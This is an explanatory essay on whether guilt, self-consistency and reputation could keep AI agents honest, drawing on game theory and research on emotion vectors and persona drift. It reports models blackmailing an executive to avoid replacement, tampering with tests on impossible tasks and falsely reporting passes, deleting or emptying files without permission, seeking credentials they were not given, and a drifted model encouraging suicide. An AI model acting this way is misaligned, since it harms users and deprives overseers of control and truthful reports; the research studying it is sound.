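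Players score 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If apologies carry no penalty and everyone believes them, a player who fakes apologies and keeps defecting scores 3 points a round against a forgiving partner, while two guilt-prone players score about 2 each. Faking therefore spreads, and forgiving is no longer an advantage.

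If apologising lowers a player's payoff, this can prevent faked apologies, even when guilt-prone players and fakers lose the same amount. A guilt-prone player who apologises returns to a long cooperative relationship, whereas a faker gets one more round of cheating before having to apologise again. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this to two people who have each stolen a cupcake. One hopes for many years on good terms with the baker, and the other plans to steal another cupcake tomorrow.

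The number of points a player should lose by apologizing depends on how easy guilt is to fake. In games averaging 20 rounds, when fake apologies succeeded 95 percent of the time, guilt was most likely to evolve if apologizing took away 0.4 points. When fakes succeeded 90 percent of the time, the best loss was 0.2 points. When they succeeded less often than that, any loss made guilt less likely to evolve. Making players lose points for apologizing is therefore partly a substitute for being able to tell whether an apology is sincere.

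Language models are a difficult case because they can produce a convincing apology on request. Rosenstock told Science News that for a present-day chatbot, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". She also asked what, other than money, could count as a verifiable cost for an AI.

### What an instance that resets would lack

The successful version of guilt depends on a running count of wrongs, a partner who returns, guilt that the partner can see, and a penalty that matters to the agent that bears it. A language model instance that forgets each session has trouble meeting each of these conditions, though the count is less of a problem than one might expect.

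Suppose a reforming player lost its memory after every round. It would defect, lose points to guilt, forget, and defect again in the next round, just like a player who loses points to guilt but never reforms. Two such players would finish ten rounds with −11 points each, while players with memory earn 7.9. If all ten rounds fall within one session, however, an AI instance's context window can hold the count. That is enough for the model, because every new pairing starts with a clean record and players need to remember only their current relationship.

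A returning partner is harder to provide. With these payoffs, guilt is worthwhile only if the game lasts at least three rounds. If an instance prepares one expense claim and then ends, the game has one round, and the guilt cost would have to be both above 1 and below 0, which is impossible. The company may use the same model a thousand times a month, but the instance that incurred the guilt cost in March no longer exists in April to benefit from the renewed cooperation.

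Partners also cannot easily tell whether an instance has anything like guilt. Researchers have found representations of guilt inside one language model, but an ordinary customer sees only the text. Reputation might help, though it is less reliable among strangers who can change their names.

Losing points matters in the simulations because other players stop copying the strategies of low scorers. Nothing comparable happens to an AI instance, because its weights stay the same however badly its session goes. If it offered to repay the forty dollars for the invented dinner, it would be using the company's own money.

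### Tests with language models

The players in these simulations have no feelings and are not language models. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, notes that such models explain how behaviour evolves but do not identify the psychological trait that produces it. Any trait that made a player accept a loss and reform would have the same effect as guilt. Similar caution applies to language models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of them can reproduce how human groups cooperate, although individual agents follow somewhat different rules than people do when responding to their neighbours.

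Two studies have nevertheless tested parts of the idea on language models. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a simulated 13-turn struggle to survive. The agents could share a battery or tap a forbidden power grid, and their instructions said that tapping the grid would harm people in hospitals and homes. In one version, the software kept a guilt variable for each agent, which rose whenever the agent tapped the grid. When the variable was above a threshold, the text the agent read included a description of the guilt.

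This system, which also tracked satisfaction after helpful acts, reduced violations by up to 54 percent. It raised cooperation by more than 1,000 percent, though the agents had hardly cooperated before. Some agents apologised or gave away power without being told to. So software outside the weights can supply the missing count, and the count can influence behaviour. But the guilt reached the agent as a sentence in its instructions, which makes it more like a reminder than a penalty, and the figures do not separate the effect of guilt from that of satisfaction.

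*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), which Han also worked on, tested apologies directly. The researchers told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move. After exploiting its partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated about 73 percent of the time if it had apologised and 41 percent if it had not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised in that position and nearly always cooperated afterwards. With no earlier history to go on, Mistral Large 3 apologised in all 30 trials in which its partner had exploited it, and both copies then defected every time.

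One result resembles social guilt. When given a record of the previous round, Claude apologised for exploiting its partner in about 70 percent of trials if both players had apologised in that round, but in only 23 percent if it alone had. Gemini's apology rate did not clearly depend on who had apologised before.

In a second experiment, agents could back up an apology by taking on some of the partner's penalty points. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini in 8, and mutual cooperation followed every time. Mistral took on points in all 30 trials, but mutual cooperation followed only once. Claude took on points in 14 trials, and mutual cooperation followed in 3 of those, compared with 9 of the 16 trials in which it only apologised.

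Payment was therefore an unreliable sign of what would happen next. But the payments were hardly costly, because the transferred points had no effect on any later payoff and the game ended after the next move. An agent that paid had no lasting loss and no future cooperation to gain, so the result is weaker evidence against the theory of costly guilt than it seems to be.

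## The representation of guilt inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Experiments on apologies record what language models write after exploiting a partner, but not what happens inside a model as it writes. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They looked for representations of 171 emotions, including guilt, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether these representations affect what the model does. They call the result "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, partly because of an internal representation of that emotion. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

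### From stories to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations. In this kind of research, a vector is a direction in the space of those numbers. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more active the vector is.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one:

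$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation on stories about emotion $e$, and $v_e$ is the vector for that emotion. Finally, the researchers removed the main patterns that also appear when the model reads emotionally neutral text.

The researchers checked the vectors in several ways. In a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrate its emotion. The vectors also responded to prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In the most telling check, only a number in the prompt changed. A user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and as the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

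Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the work with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these lists could also identify the emotion in a story, even on new topics and when the writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Success at that task therefore doesn't show that a model represents guilt in any deeper sense than static word vectors do. But this method cannot test the Tylenol result and has no bearing on experiments that change a model's behaviour.

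### What activates the "guilty" vector

The "guilty" vector makes the model more likely to produce the words "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed", and less likely to produce "calm". So the vector seems to combine guilt and shame, which psychologists distinguish.

In the researchers' prompt for evoking guilt, a user forgot their mother's birthday, and she found out that they had been at a party instead of calling her. The "guilty" vector was active just before the model's reply. But the guilt in this example is the user's, because the assistant did nothing wrong. The result is good evidence that the model can recognise a situation that calls for guilt, but much weaker evidence that it represents itself as guilty when it has done something wrong.

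### Steering, blackmail and cheating

If a vector is active before a model cheats, it may have contributed to the cheating or merely accompanied it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while it works:

$$h' = h + \alpha N \hat{v}_e$$

In this formula, $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{v}_e$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, and $N$ is the typical size of activations at that layer. The strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the added vector relative to $N$, so at 0.05 the researchers add a vector one-twentieth as long as a typical activation. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the emotion.

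Sofroniew and colleagues used steering in a test where the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials. *Registering a prediction based on Anthropic's emotions paper*, a LessWrong post, quotes the paper as finding that, at steering strength 0.05, the rate rose to 72 percent when the researchers steered towards "desperate" and to 66 percent when they steered away from "calm". It fell to zero when they steered towards "calm" or away from "desperate". The released version rarely blackmails anyone, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these tests.

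Steering the model towards desperation had a similar effect on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. It raised the rate of cheating from roughly 5 percent to roughly 70 percent, according to *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a commentary on the study. Some of the cheating transcripts read as composed and methodical, so a reader had no sign that anything was pushing the model to cheat.

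Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter summary of the research, also describes steering with "anger" and "nervous" in the blackmail test, but gives no result for "guilty". The closest substitute is "nervous". When the researchers reduced it, blackmail became more common, as if the model had lost some hesitation. Anticipated guilt is supposed to cause similar hesitation, but whether the "guilty" vector would also restrain the model is an open question.

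### Guilt in a later Claude model

More direct evidence on guilt comes from the system card, or test report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It describes a training task in which the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. While the model considered emptying the files instead, a pattern that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model still emptied them.

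The episode shows that this pattern is not always enough to stop the model. Nobody knows how often the same pattern preceded a decision to stop, so one episode cannot rule out that guilt sometimes restrains it. Anthropic found something similar in the later Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes destructive actions while its internal activity indicates awareness that they are transgressive.

Steering experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview give more reason to think that guilt could restrain a model. The researchers took real sessions that had ended in destructive acts, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue from just before the act. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often, while steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" had the opposite effect. Steering towards calm had prevented blackmail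 in Sonnet 4.5, so the effect of an emotion evidently depends on the kind of misconduct, and perhaps on the model.

In another experiment, the researchers amplified a pattern for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given. Strong amplification made it stop and refuse. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more likely, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that a weak signal introduces the forbidden idea, while a strong one engages a "guilt/refusal circuit". "Guilt" is a generous term, since the three emotion vectors most similar to the pattern were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", and even those were only slightly similar.

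### Emotions without a lasting mood

The emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 are local, which is the study's most important finding for comparing models with people. They represent the emotion that matters for the passage the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a thief who regrets a burglary, the vectors track the thief's emotions, and they may return to tracking the assistant's once the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of lasting neural activity that represents the assistant's own emotional state.

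The model can still recover such a state from the text. A mechanism called attention lets it draw on its earlier processing of the text in its context window as it processes each new token. In one test, a user planning an anniversary party said in one version of the prompt that the marriage had been going well, and in the other that it had been going badly. The description of the party was identical in both versions, but the model's later layers continued to represent the difference while processing that description. The "happy" vector was considerably more active before the reply in the version with the happy marriage.

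This suggests how the two kinds of guilt might work in a model, although the study tested neither. Anticipated guilt could operate within a single context window. Suppose an instance is preparing an expense claim and writes in its reasoning that it could add a dinner that never took place. That sentence could activate the "guilty" vector and make a refusal more likely in the next sentence. The instance would not need to remember an earlier offence, because training has already linked false claims with guilt. This resembles the quick twinge in Baumeister's account, except that an employee's twinge comes from something the employee once did or felt.

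Retrospective guilt could operate until the session ends. If the instance has already added the dinner, the false entry is in its context window, and a later question about receipts could activate the vector again. The end of the session removes the text and the activations, so guilt over the dinner would end too, unless software carries a record into a later session. Even then, the next instance would have to reconstruct the guilt by reading the record, much as an amnesic patient has to rely on what other people say.

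A record may not be enough, though. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, gave eight small open models a description of a character's past conduct and asked them to choose the character's next act. One choice was how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. A record of good deeds generally made the moral choice more likely. A record of bad deeds had much less effect, and only one model, Ministral, clearly tended to make up for them. This is indirect evidence about guilt, because the models had not committed the wrongs themselves. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a note about last spring's dinner would by itself make an instance want to repay forty dollars.

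Adding an emotion to the record might help or backfire. *Sentipolis* (2026), a system for simulating societies of AI agents, tags its agents' memories with emotions to prevent "emotional amnesia", the failure of emotions to carry over from one encounter to the next. However, *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that remorse led the models it tested to judge acts as more acceptable, although negative emotions generally had the opposite effect. A note that records remorse could therefore lead an agent to judge its own act more leniently. Experiments on agents with memory are needed to show how stored notes affect conduct in practice.

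There is also reason to doubt that cheating leaves a model in anything like a guilty state. In Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" vector became less active once a cheating solution passed the tests. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, using a vector for a task going badly. Its activity rose over the turns before the model tampered with a test, peaked just afterwards and then fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks. When the model failed honestly, the activity stayed high. Guilt would instead make the model's state worse after it cheated. Neither vector was a measure of guilt, however, so a separate guilt signal could have risen unnoticed.

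### Emotions or situations

The vectors' emotion labels may also be misleading. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the cosmologist Hiranya Peiris (2026) argues that the model may represent situations rather than emotions, such as having few options left or being watched after breaking a rule. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would partly capture the situation. Steering with that vector would therefore change the model's behaviour even if nothing in the model were organised around emotions.

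Peiris points to a case in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect final proof. Peiris thinks this fits a representation of finishing a piece of work better than one of satisfaction. But a person who wrongly believes a proof is correct is also satisfied with it, so the example seems less decisive than Peiris suggests.

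The experiments on Qwen give the objection better support. The bad-task vector mostly promotes words about attempts and inability, and few about feelings. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cut cheating on one impossible task from 97 to 39 percent by subtracting a moderate amount of this vector, a larger reduction than they got by subtracting desperation. Subtracting twice as much of the bad-task vector stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. The vector apparently carried information about failure that the model needed.

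If Peiris is right, the "guilty" vector may stand for something like "someone has broken a rule and may be blamed". That could still restrain a model, but a developer who monitored only the emotion vectors might miss misconduct that the model represents in other terms. Peiris proposes checking this on episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported other internal patterns for those episodes, but no emotion vectors.

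### Whether guilt has to be felt

A broader objection is that all of these vectors only represent human text. Anthropic's researchers themselves say that the model learned them by predicting what people write, and Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that Claude feels guilty, but a weak reason to doubt that a representation of guilt could affect what Claude does, because the steering experiments changed the model's behavior by changing representations learned from the same text.

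A more serious difficulty is that the same "guilty" vector can represent the guilt of the user, a thief in a story or the assistant, whereas guilt restrains people because the deed is their own. *The Pain Axis* (2026) tries to address the corresponding problem for pain by looking in 25 open models for a representation of pain as happening now and "to me", as distinct from information about someone else's pain. A convincing test of guilt would similarly need to distinguish "I filed a false claim" from "a false claim was filed".

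Baumeister argues that guilt works because it is unpleasant. If a model has no unpleasant states, it has nothing to escape, and guilt cannot deter it the way a fine deters a person. But steering changed the probabilities of the model's next words directly, without relying on a wish to escape, just as a habit can stop someone who feels nothing. Guilt that a model does not feel could therefore restrain an instance that has nothing personal to lose.

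Such guilt would be easier to remove than a person's, because the model's developer could turn down the "guilty" vector in every copy of the model at once. An instance in ordinary use cannot subtract a vector from its own activations, so in that respect its guilt might be as far beyond its control as the employee's.

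## Self-consistency and drift: experiments on whether models keep an identity

People with a strong moral identity keep a rule because breaking it would be out of character. Even a model that feels no guilt might do the same, but only if it had some view of itself that affected its conduct and lasted at least until the end of the task. Psychologists have tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for signs of such a view, and computer scientists have measured how well other models stay in character.

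### Essays about Vladimir Putin

In an induced-compliance experiment, a researcher gets people to write an essay against their own opinion and then asks for their opinion again. Their opinion usually moves towards the position they argued for. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the mismatch between belief and conduct makes people uncomfortable, and they reduce the discomfort by changing the belief. The theory predicts a larger change in people who think they chose to write the essay, because those who were following orders can blame the orders.

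In the first study in *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing about Vladimir Putin changed how GPT-4o rated him. The model wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. After each essay, the researchers announced an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, using its broad knowledge and not the essay. Its ratings still shifted towards the position it had argued. Compared with the control, favourable essays raised the ratings by a Cohen's $d$ of 2.16 and hostile essays lowered them by 1.80. Cohen's $d$ is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

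A language model might do this without any view of itself, since praise in the context window makes further praise more likely. In the second study, with 900 essays, the researchers therefore varied the instructions. They ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay in some chats. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

| Comparison of ratings (Cohen's $d$) | Ordered to write | Told it could choose |
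|---|---|---|
| Favourable essay against control | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Hostile essay against control | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| Favourable essay against hostile essay | 3.23 | 4.18 |

The apparent choice had a clear effect after favourable essays and a much smaller one after hostile essays, where it was not statistically significant in the numerical ratings alone. Lehr and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the fact that choice tended to make all the ratings slightly more positive. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, grade the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has developed something that functions like a human sense of self, but they call it mimicry and do not claim that the model is conscious.

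Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, with a version in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings shifted regardless of who had written the essay. The critics add that small changes in wording often have large and odd effects on language models, so a sentence about free choice could alter the ratings without involving a self. This explains the basic shift well but the second study less completely, because the critics did not retest the choice instruction. Lehr and colleagues say in their *Reply to Cummins et al* that new data invalidate the criticism.

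*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a replication of the induced-compliance experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. Writing the essay changed people's attitudes, but those who could choose whether to write it changed no more than those who could not. This makes GPT-4o's result stranger, because the model showed an effect of choice that psychologists had long described but the replication did not find in people. GPT-4o may have learned the effect from descriptions of dissonance theory, especially as the prompt followed the standard wording of such experiments. If so, the effect should shrink when researchers offer the choice in an unfamiliar way.

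Even taken at face value, this is a poor model of moral identity. Moral identity leads people to act in keeping with their self-image, whereas dissonance leads them to change their attitudes to fit what they have already done. If a model followed this pattern, an instance that had just added a false dinner to an expense claim might become more lenient about false dinners.

The effect also arose within a single chat, in which GPT-4o wrote the essay and then rated Putin. The researchers had switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, so the essay would not have influenced a new chat.

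### An agent that stopped being Paul

Some models respond to information about who they are. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associated their own names with good things, but this preference vanished when the researchers used an interface that didn't indicate the models' identity. Telling the models their true names brought the preference back.

In February 2026, a personal AI agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and saying it had no direct access to Discord, the chat service they were using. The agent received regular automated messages telling it to check for anything that needed doing, and Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that these repeated checks had worn the persona away. But in 46 tests with the persona in place,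 including an exact replay of the incident, nothing went wrong.

The cause was a software fault. The software included the description of Paul in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) only when a session began and left it out on later turns, although the whole conversation remained in the context window. When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault, 37 of 40 sessions showed some failure, compared with none of 20 sessions in which the software supplied the description every time.

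The conversation could sometimes sustain the persona without the description. After a rich exchange with a person, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions. After a single automated check, it lost the persona in all ten sessions, and restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten.

Users could easily have missed the change. When the user contradicted the agent, as in the original incident, about a third of the affected sessions returned to normal conversation. Fraile Navarro then asked 18 such agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, and most said they were Claude. In the comparison group, which had the description throughout, all 17 answered as Paul.

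The experiment shows that a record of having been Paul is not enough to make a model continue as Paul. It does not quite establish that the identity Claude acquired in training outlasts one that an operator assigns, because the coding software in which the agent ran had its own system prompt, also for an agent called Claude, and that prompt stayed in place.

The experiment also did not test whether the agent's conduct changed along with its name. If its honesty comes from training, an agent that no longer calls itself Paul might still refuse to invent a dinner. If the operator had put the rule about receipts in the description of Paul, the agent would have lost the rule when it lost the persona.

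### Five scores for identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, tried to measure such failures systematically. They proposed five scores, each from 0 to 1, and applied them to agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Each of five tests challenged a different part of the agent's identity.

| Score | What it measures | Self-description test | Recall test | Rewording test | New-session test | Disruption test |
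|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Stating the assigned name and role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuity | Using facts from earlier in the session | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency | Giving the same answer to reworded questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | Describing itself the same way in later sessions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery | Returning to the original description after a disruption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

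The row of zeros for identifiability looks damning, but it may owe a lot to the scoring. An agent's answer counts only if it falls within a set distance of the expected one, and Perrier and Bennett accept that a looser rule might give a higher score. The score for persistence has a similar problem. It amounts to

$$\mathcal{P} = 1-\frac{\bar{d}}{d_{\text{max}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the agent's descriptions of itself in one session and the next, $d_{\text{max}}$ is the largest distance between its descriptions in any two sessions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With only two sessions, there is only one distance, so the average and the largest are the same. Unless the two descriptions are identical, the fraction is then almost exactly 1 and the score is almost exactly 0. An agent that slightly rewords its description would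 score about the same as one that claims to be somebody else.

In one test, the agent's account of its role and version had moved well away from the original by the sixth turn, but its main directive and catchphrase had hardly changed. The directive matters more for compliance than the version number does. Identity scores had no simple relation to how well the agents planned. Some agents planned well after failing to recover their original identity, and agents with perfect persistence planned worse when they could retrieve notes from an earlier session.

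### Drift from the assistant character

Most models act as a helpful assistant unless someone assigns them another persona, and they do not always stay in character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which copies of LLaMA-2-70B drifted from their assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to each other.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded the activations while each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and while it answered as the ordinary assistant. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like its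 current character is.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama came to act as a romantic companion and encouraged thoughts of suicide.

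The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis after its reply, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The drift was therefore not mainly an accumulation of small steps, and a model that drifts during a conversation about its inner life may move back once the user asks for a checklist.

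Lu and colleagues tested whether a model out of character also behaves worse by asking Qwen to play a role and then making a harmful request. The further the role had taken Qwen from its assistant character, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The kind of role also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen complied more often as the demon.

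Developers can limit the drift by changing the activations directly:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the model's activation, $v$ is the direction of the Assistant Axis, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the model's position along that axis. The formula raises the position to $\tau$ if it falls below that floor and otherwise changes nothing. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, with no loss of ability on the tests the researchers ran.

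Those three models were already well behind the best when the study appeared. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested 23 models from ten organisations using donated records of real coding sessions. At 12 points in a 1,242-turn session, they copied the context window, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session itself. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (fully out of character) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

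For 17 of the 23 models, answers scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. For example, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might say it likes Python when asked for its favourite programming language. Drift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. It also did not reliably disappear when the software compressed the conversation.

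This seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models in character, but Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding, Yu and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the models about themselves. Their sessions were also far longer.

A preference for Python is harmless, and *ContextEcho* measures tone and self-description, not values. Its closest test of rule-following requires the model to output one command and nothing else. Some Claude models that drifted more followed this instruction less often. But models continuing the same coding task used their tools more accurately after the real session, probably because they still had the details of the task in context.

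Two further results suggest that a session does not change a model the way experience changes a person. Records from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, shifted the tone about as much as the original record did. A short reminder of how the assistant should answer restored the usual tone in nearly all the models tested. Control exchanges had a similar effect, so the reminder may work more by changing the style of the recent text than by restoring an identity.

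### Trained disposition as a kind of habit

This kind of drift looks much like what happens to a habit when the setting changes, as it did for the popcorn eaters in the meeting room. The closest thing a model has to a habit is a trained disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain kinds of text. The weights hold it, so it needs no memory of earlier sessions, just as amnesic patients kept habits they could not remember forming. A trained disposition can also keep a model honest without guilt or any thought about what sort of agent it is.

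A model's identity, like a habit, can fail when the cues are wrong. In Lu and colleagues' study, the three models gave harmful responses 65 to 89 percent of the time when a prompt assigned them a dangerous persona, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent without such a prompt.

The important difference is how the disposition forms. An employee who has filed honest claims for ten years built the habit by filing them. A model first learns from text that people wrote. The Assistant Axis already exists at that stage and mostly reflects helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Developers then train the model to play the assistant. Part of that training rewards the model's own responses, so its conduct plays some role, but the developers decide which responses to strengthen.

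A model may therefore learn to describe itself as honest separately from learning to be honest, so its self-description is weak evidence of how it will act, for example when handling a receipt. Anthropic admits that even the people who shape the assistant do not fully know what character they have made.

A trained disposition is also the same in every copy of a model. A company can give a model ten thousand trial claims before it handles a real one, and the results apply to every instance the company later runs. No employer can test a new employee like that. But if the trials miss a situation in which the model pads claims, every instance has the same weakness, and a thousand of them may meet that situation in the same week.

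### An unstable identity or an unusually steady character

Perrier and Bennett argue in their position paper that language model agents have an identity crisis. The underlying models keep no record between exchanges. They also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get contradictory answers. Small changes in wording can add up to large changes in behaviour. As more text fills the context window, the part that defines the agent may carry less weight. The agent's instructions, its surroundings and its own actions all reach the model as text, which leaves no firm boundary between the agent and a description of it. Adding memory supplies more text but removes none of these problems. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure the agents' identity before, during and after deployment, but they do not oppose using such agents.

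One can reply that a character shared by millions of instances is steadier than most people's. Because the weights do not change, the same input produces the same probabilities in December as in March, whereas employees' honesty may vary as they get tired, fall into debt or come to resent their managers. Single answers can vary randomly while the overall rate stays very stable. If a model pads one in ten thousand claims of a certain kind, it will continue at that rate until somebody changes the model or the claims.

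Sensitivity to wording is a harder problem for this reply, since no two real claims are exactly alike. A fixed set of probabilities is not very reassuring if a new form or a chatty colleague can move the model to a different part of it.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Perrier and Bennett ask whether anyone can pick out a particular agent and recognise it later, which matters for deciding who is responsible for a past act. The reply is about the persona, which matters more for predicting whether the model's future claims will be honest. A model could have a very steady character even if there were no identifiable agent to hold responsible.

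Researchers could test the points on which they disagree by offering many instances the same opportunity to pad a claim, while varying the wording, the agent's name and the length of the session beforehand. Large swings in honesty would support Perrier and Bennett. A rate of honesty that varied less than one employee's does over a year would support the reply. Existing studies show that names and tone are unstable, but they provide much less evidence about scruples. The clearest link between drift and misconduct comes from three older models that researchers had asked to play a role.

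Such an experiment would still not show that a model is honest because of who it takes itself to be. To test this, researchers could borrow the method that Cummins and colleagues used on the Putin essays. They would show an instance a padded claim, telling it in half the trials that it had written the claim and in the other half that another agent had. Then they would give it a new claim to prepare. If it were more careful after its own supposed lapse than after another agent's, its view of itself would seem to matter. Habit would be enough to explain equal care in both cases.

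## Reputation when names are cheap, from eBay to markets of AI agents

An agent's honesty helps customers only if they can tell which agents are honest. People have the same problem with strangers, and on the auction site eBay they use ratings to deal with it. After a sale, the buyer and seller each say whether they were satisfied with the other, and anyone can look up a member's ratings.

A seller's rating helps buyers decide whom to trust and gives the seller a reason to behave, since a bad rating drives away later buyers. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe reputation as both an informational device and a sanctioning institution, and note that eBay sellers with strong records can charge more. Sellers seem to care about their ratings. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received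 a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment.

Information about an agent doesn't necessarily give it a reason to behave well. A review saying that a toaster burns bread helps the next buyer but doesn't change how the toaster works. Similarly, ratings don't change how a language model with fixed weights behaves unless they enter its context window or lead someone to retrain it.

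### When a good record is worth having

Two people who expect to deal with each other many times can each punish the other by refusing to cooperate. Most eBay buyers never deal with the same seller again, so any punishment has to come from other people. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. I help you, and somebody who hears about it helps me later.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when it can last. In their simplest model, chance pairs up the players, and one of each pair can help the other. Helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the partner a larger benefit $b$. A player who helped at the last opportunity has a good record, and one who refused has a bad record. Some players never help. Others, the discriminators, help unless they know that the partner's record is bad. The discriminators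 can hold out against those who never help only if

$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

where $q$ is the chance that a player knows the partner's record. The reason is fairly simple. Refusing to help saves $c$ today. It loses the refuser $b$ later, but only if the next potential helper knows about the refusal, so the expected loss is $qb$. Refusing is a bad bargain when $qb$ is larger than $c$.

If helping lowers the helper's payoff by $c = 1$ and raises the partner's by $b = 4$, $q$ must be above 1/4. Players must also stay long enough for their records to matter, which requires an average of more than $(bq + c)/(bq - c)$ rounds. An average of two rounds is enough if everyone knows every record ($q = 1$), but players need more than 3 at $q = 0.5$ and more than 11 at $q = 0.3$.

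Reputation supports cooperation less well in large groups if news of people's behavior spreads only through bystanders. In simulations where about ten players saw each encounter, helpful strategies made up an average of 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, but only 18 percent in groups of 100. Public ratings remove that obstacle, because an eBay buyer can check a seller's record even if nobody they know has dealt with that seller.

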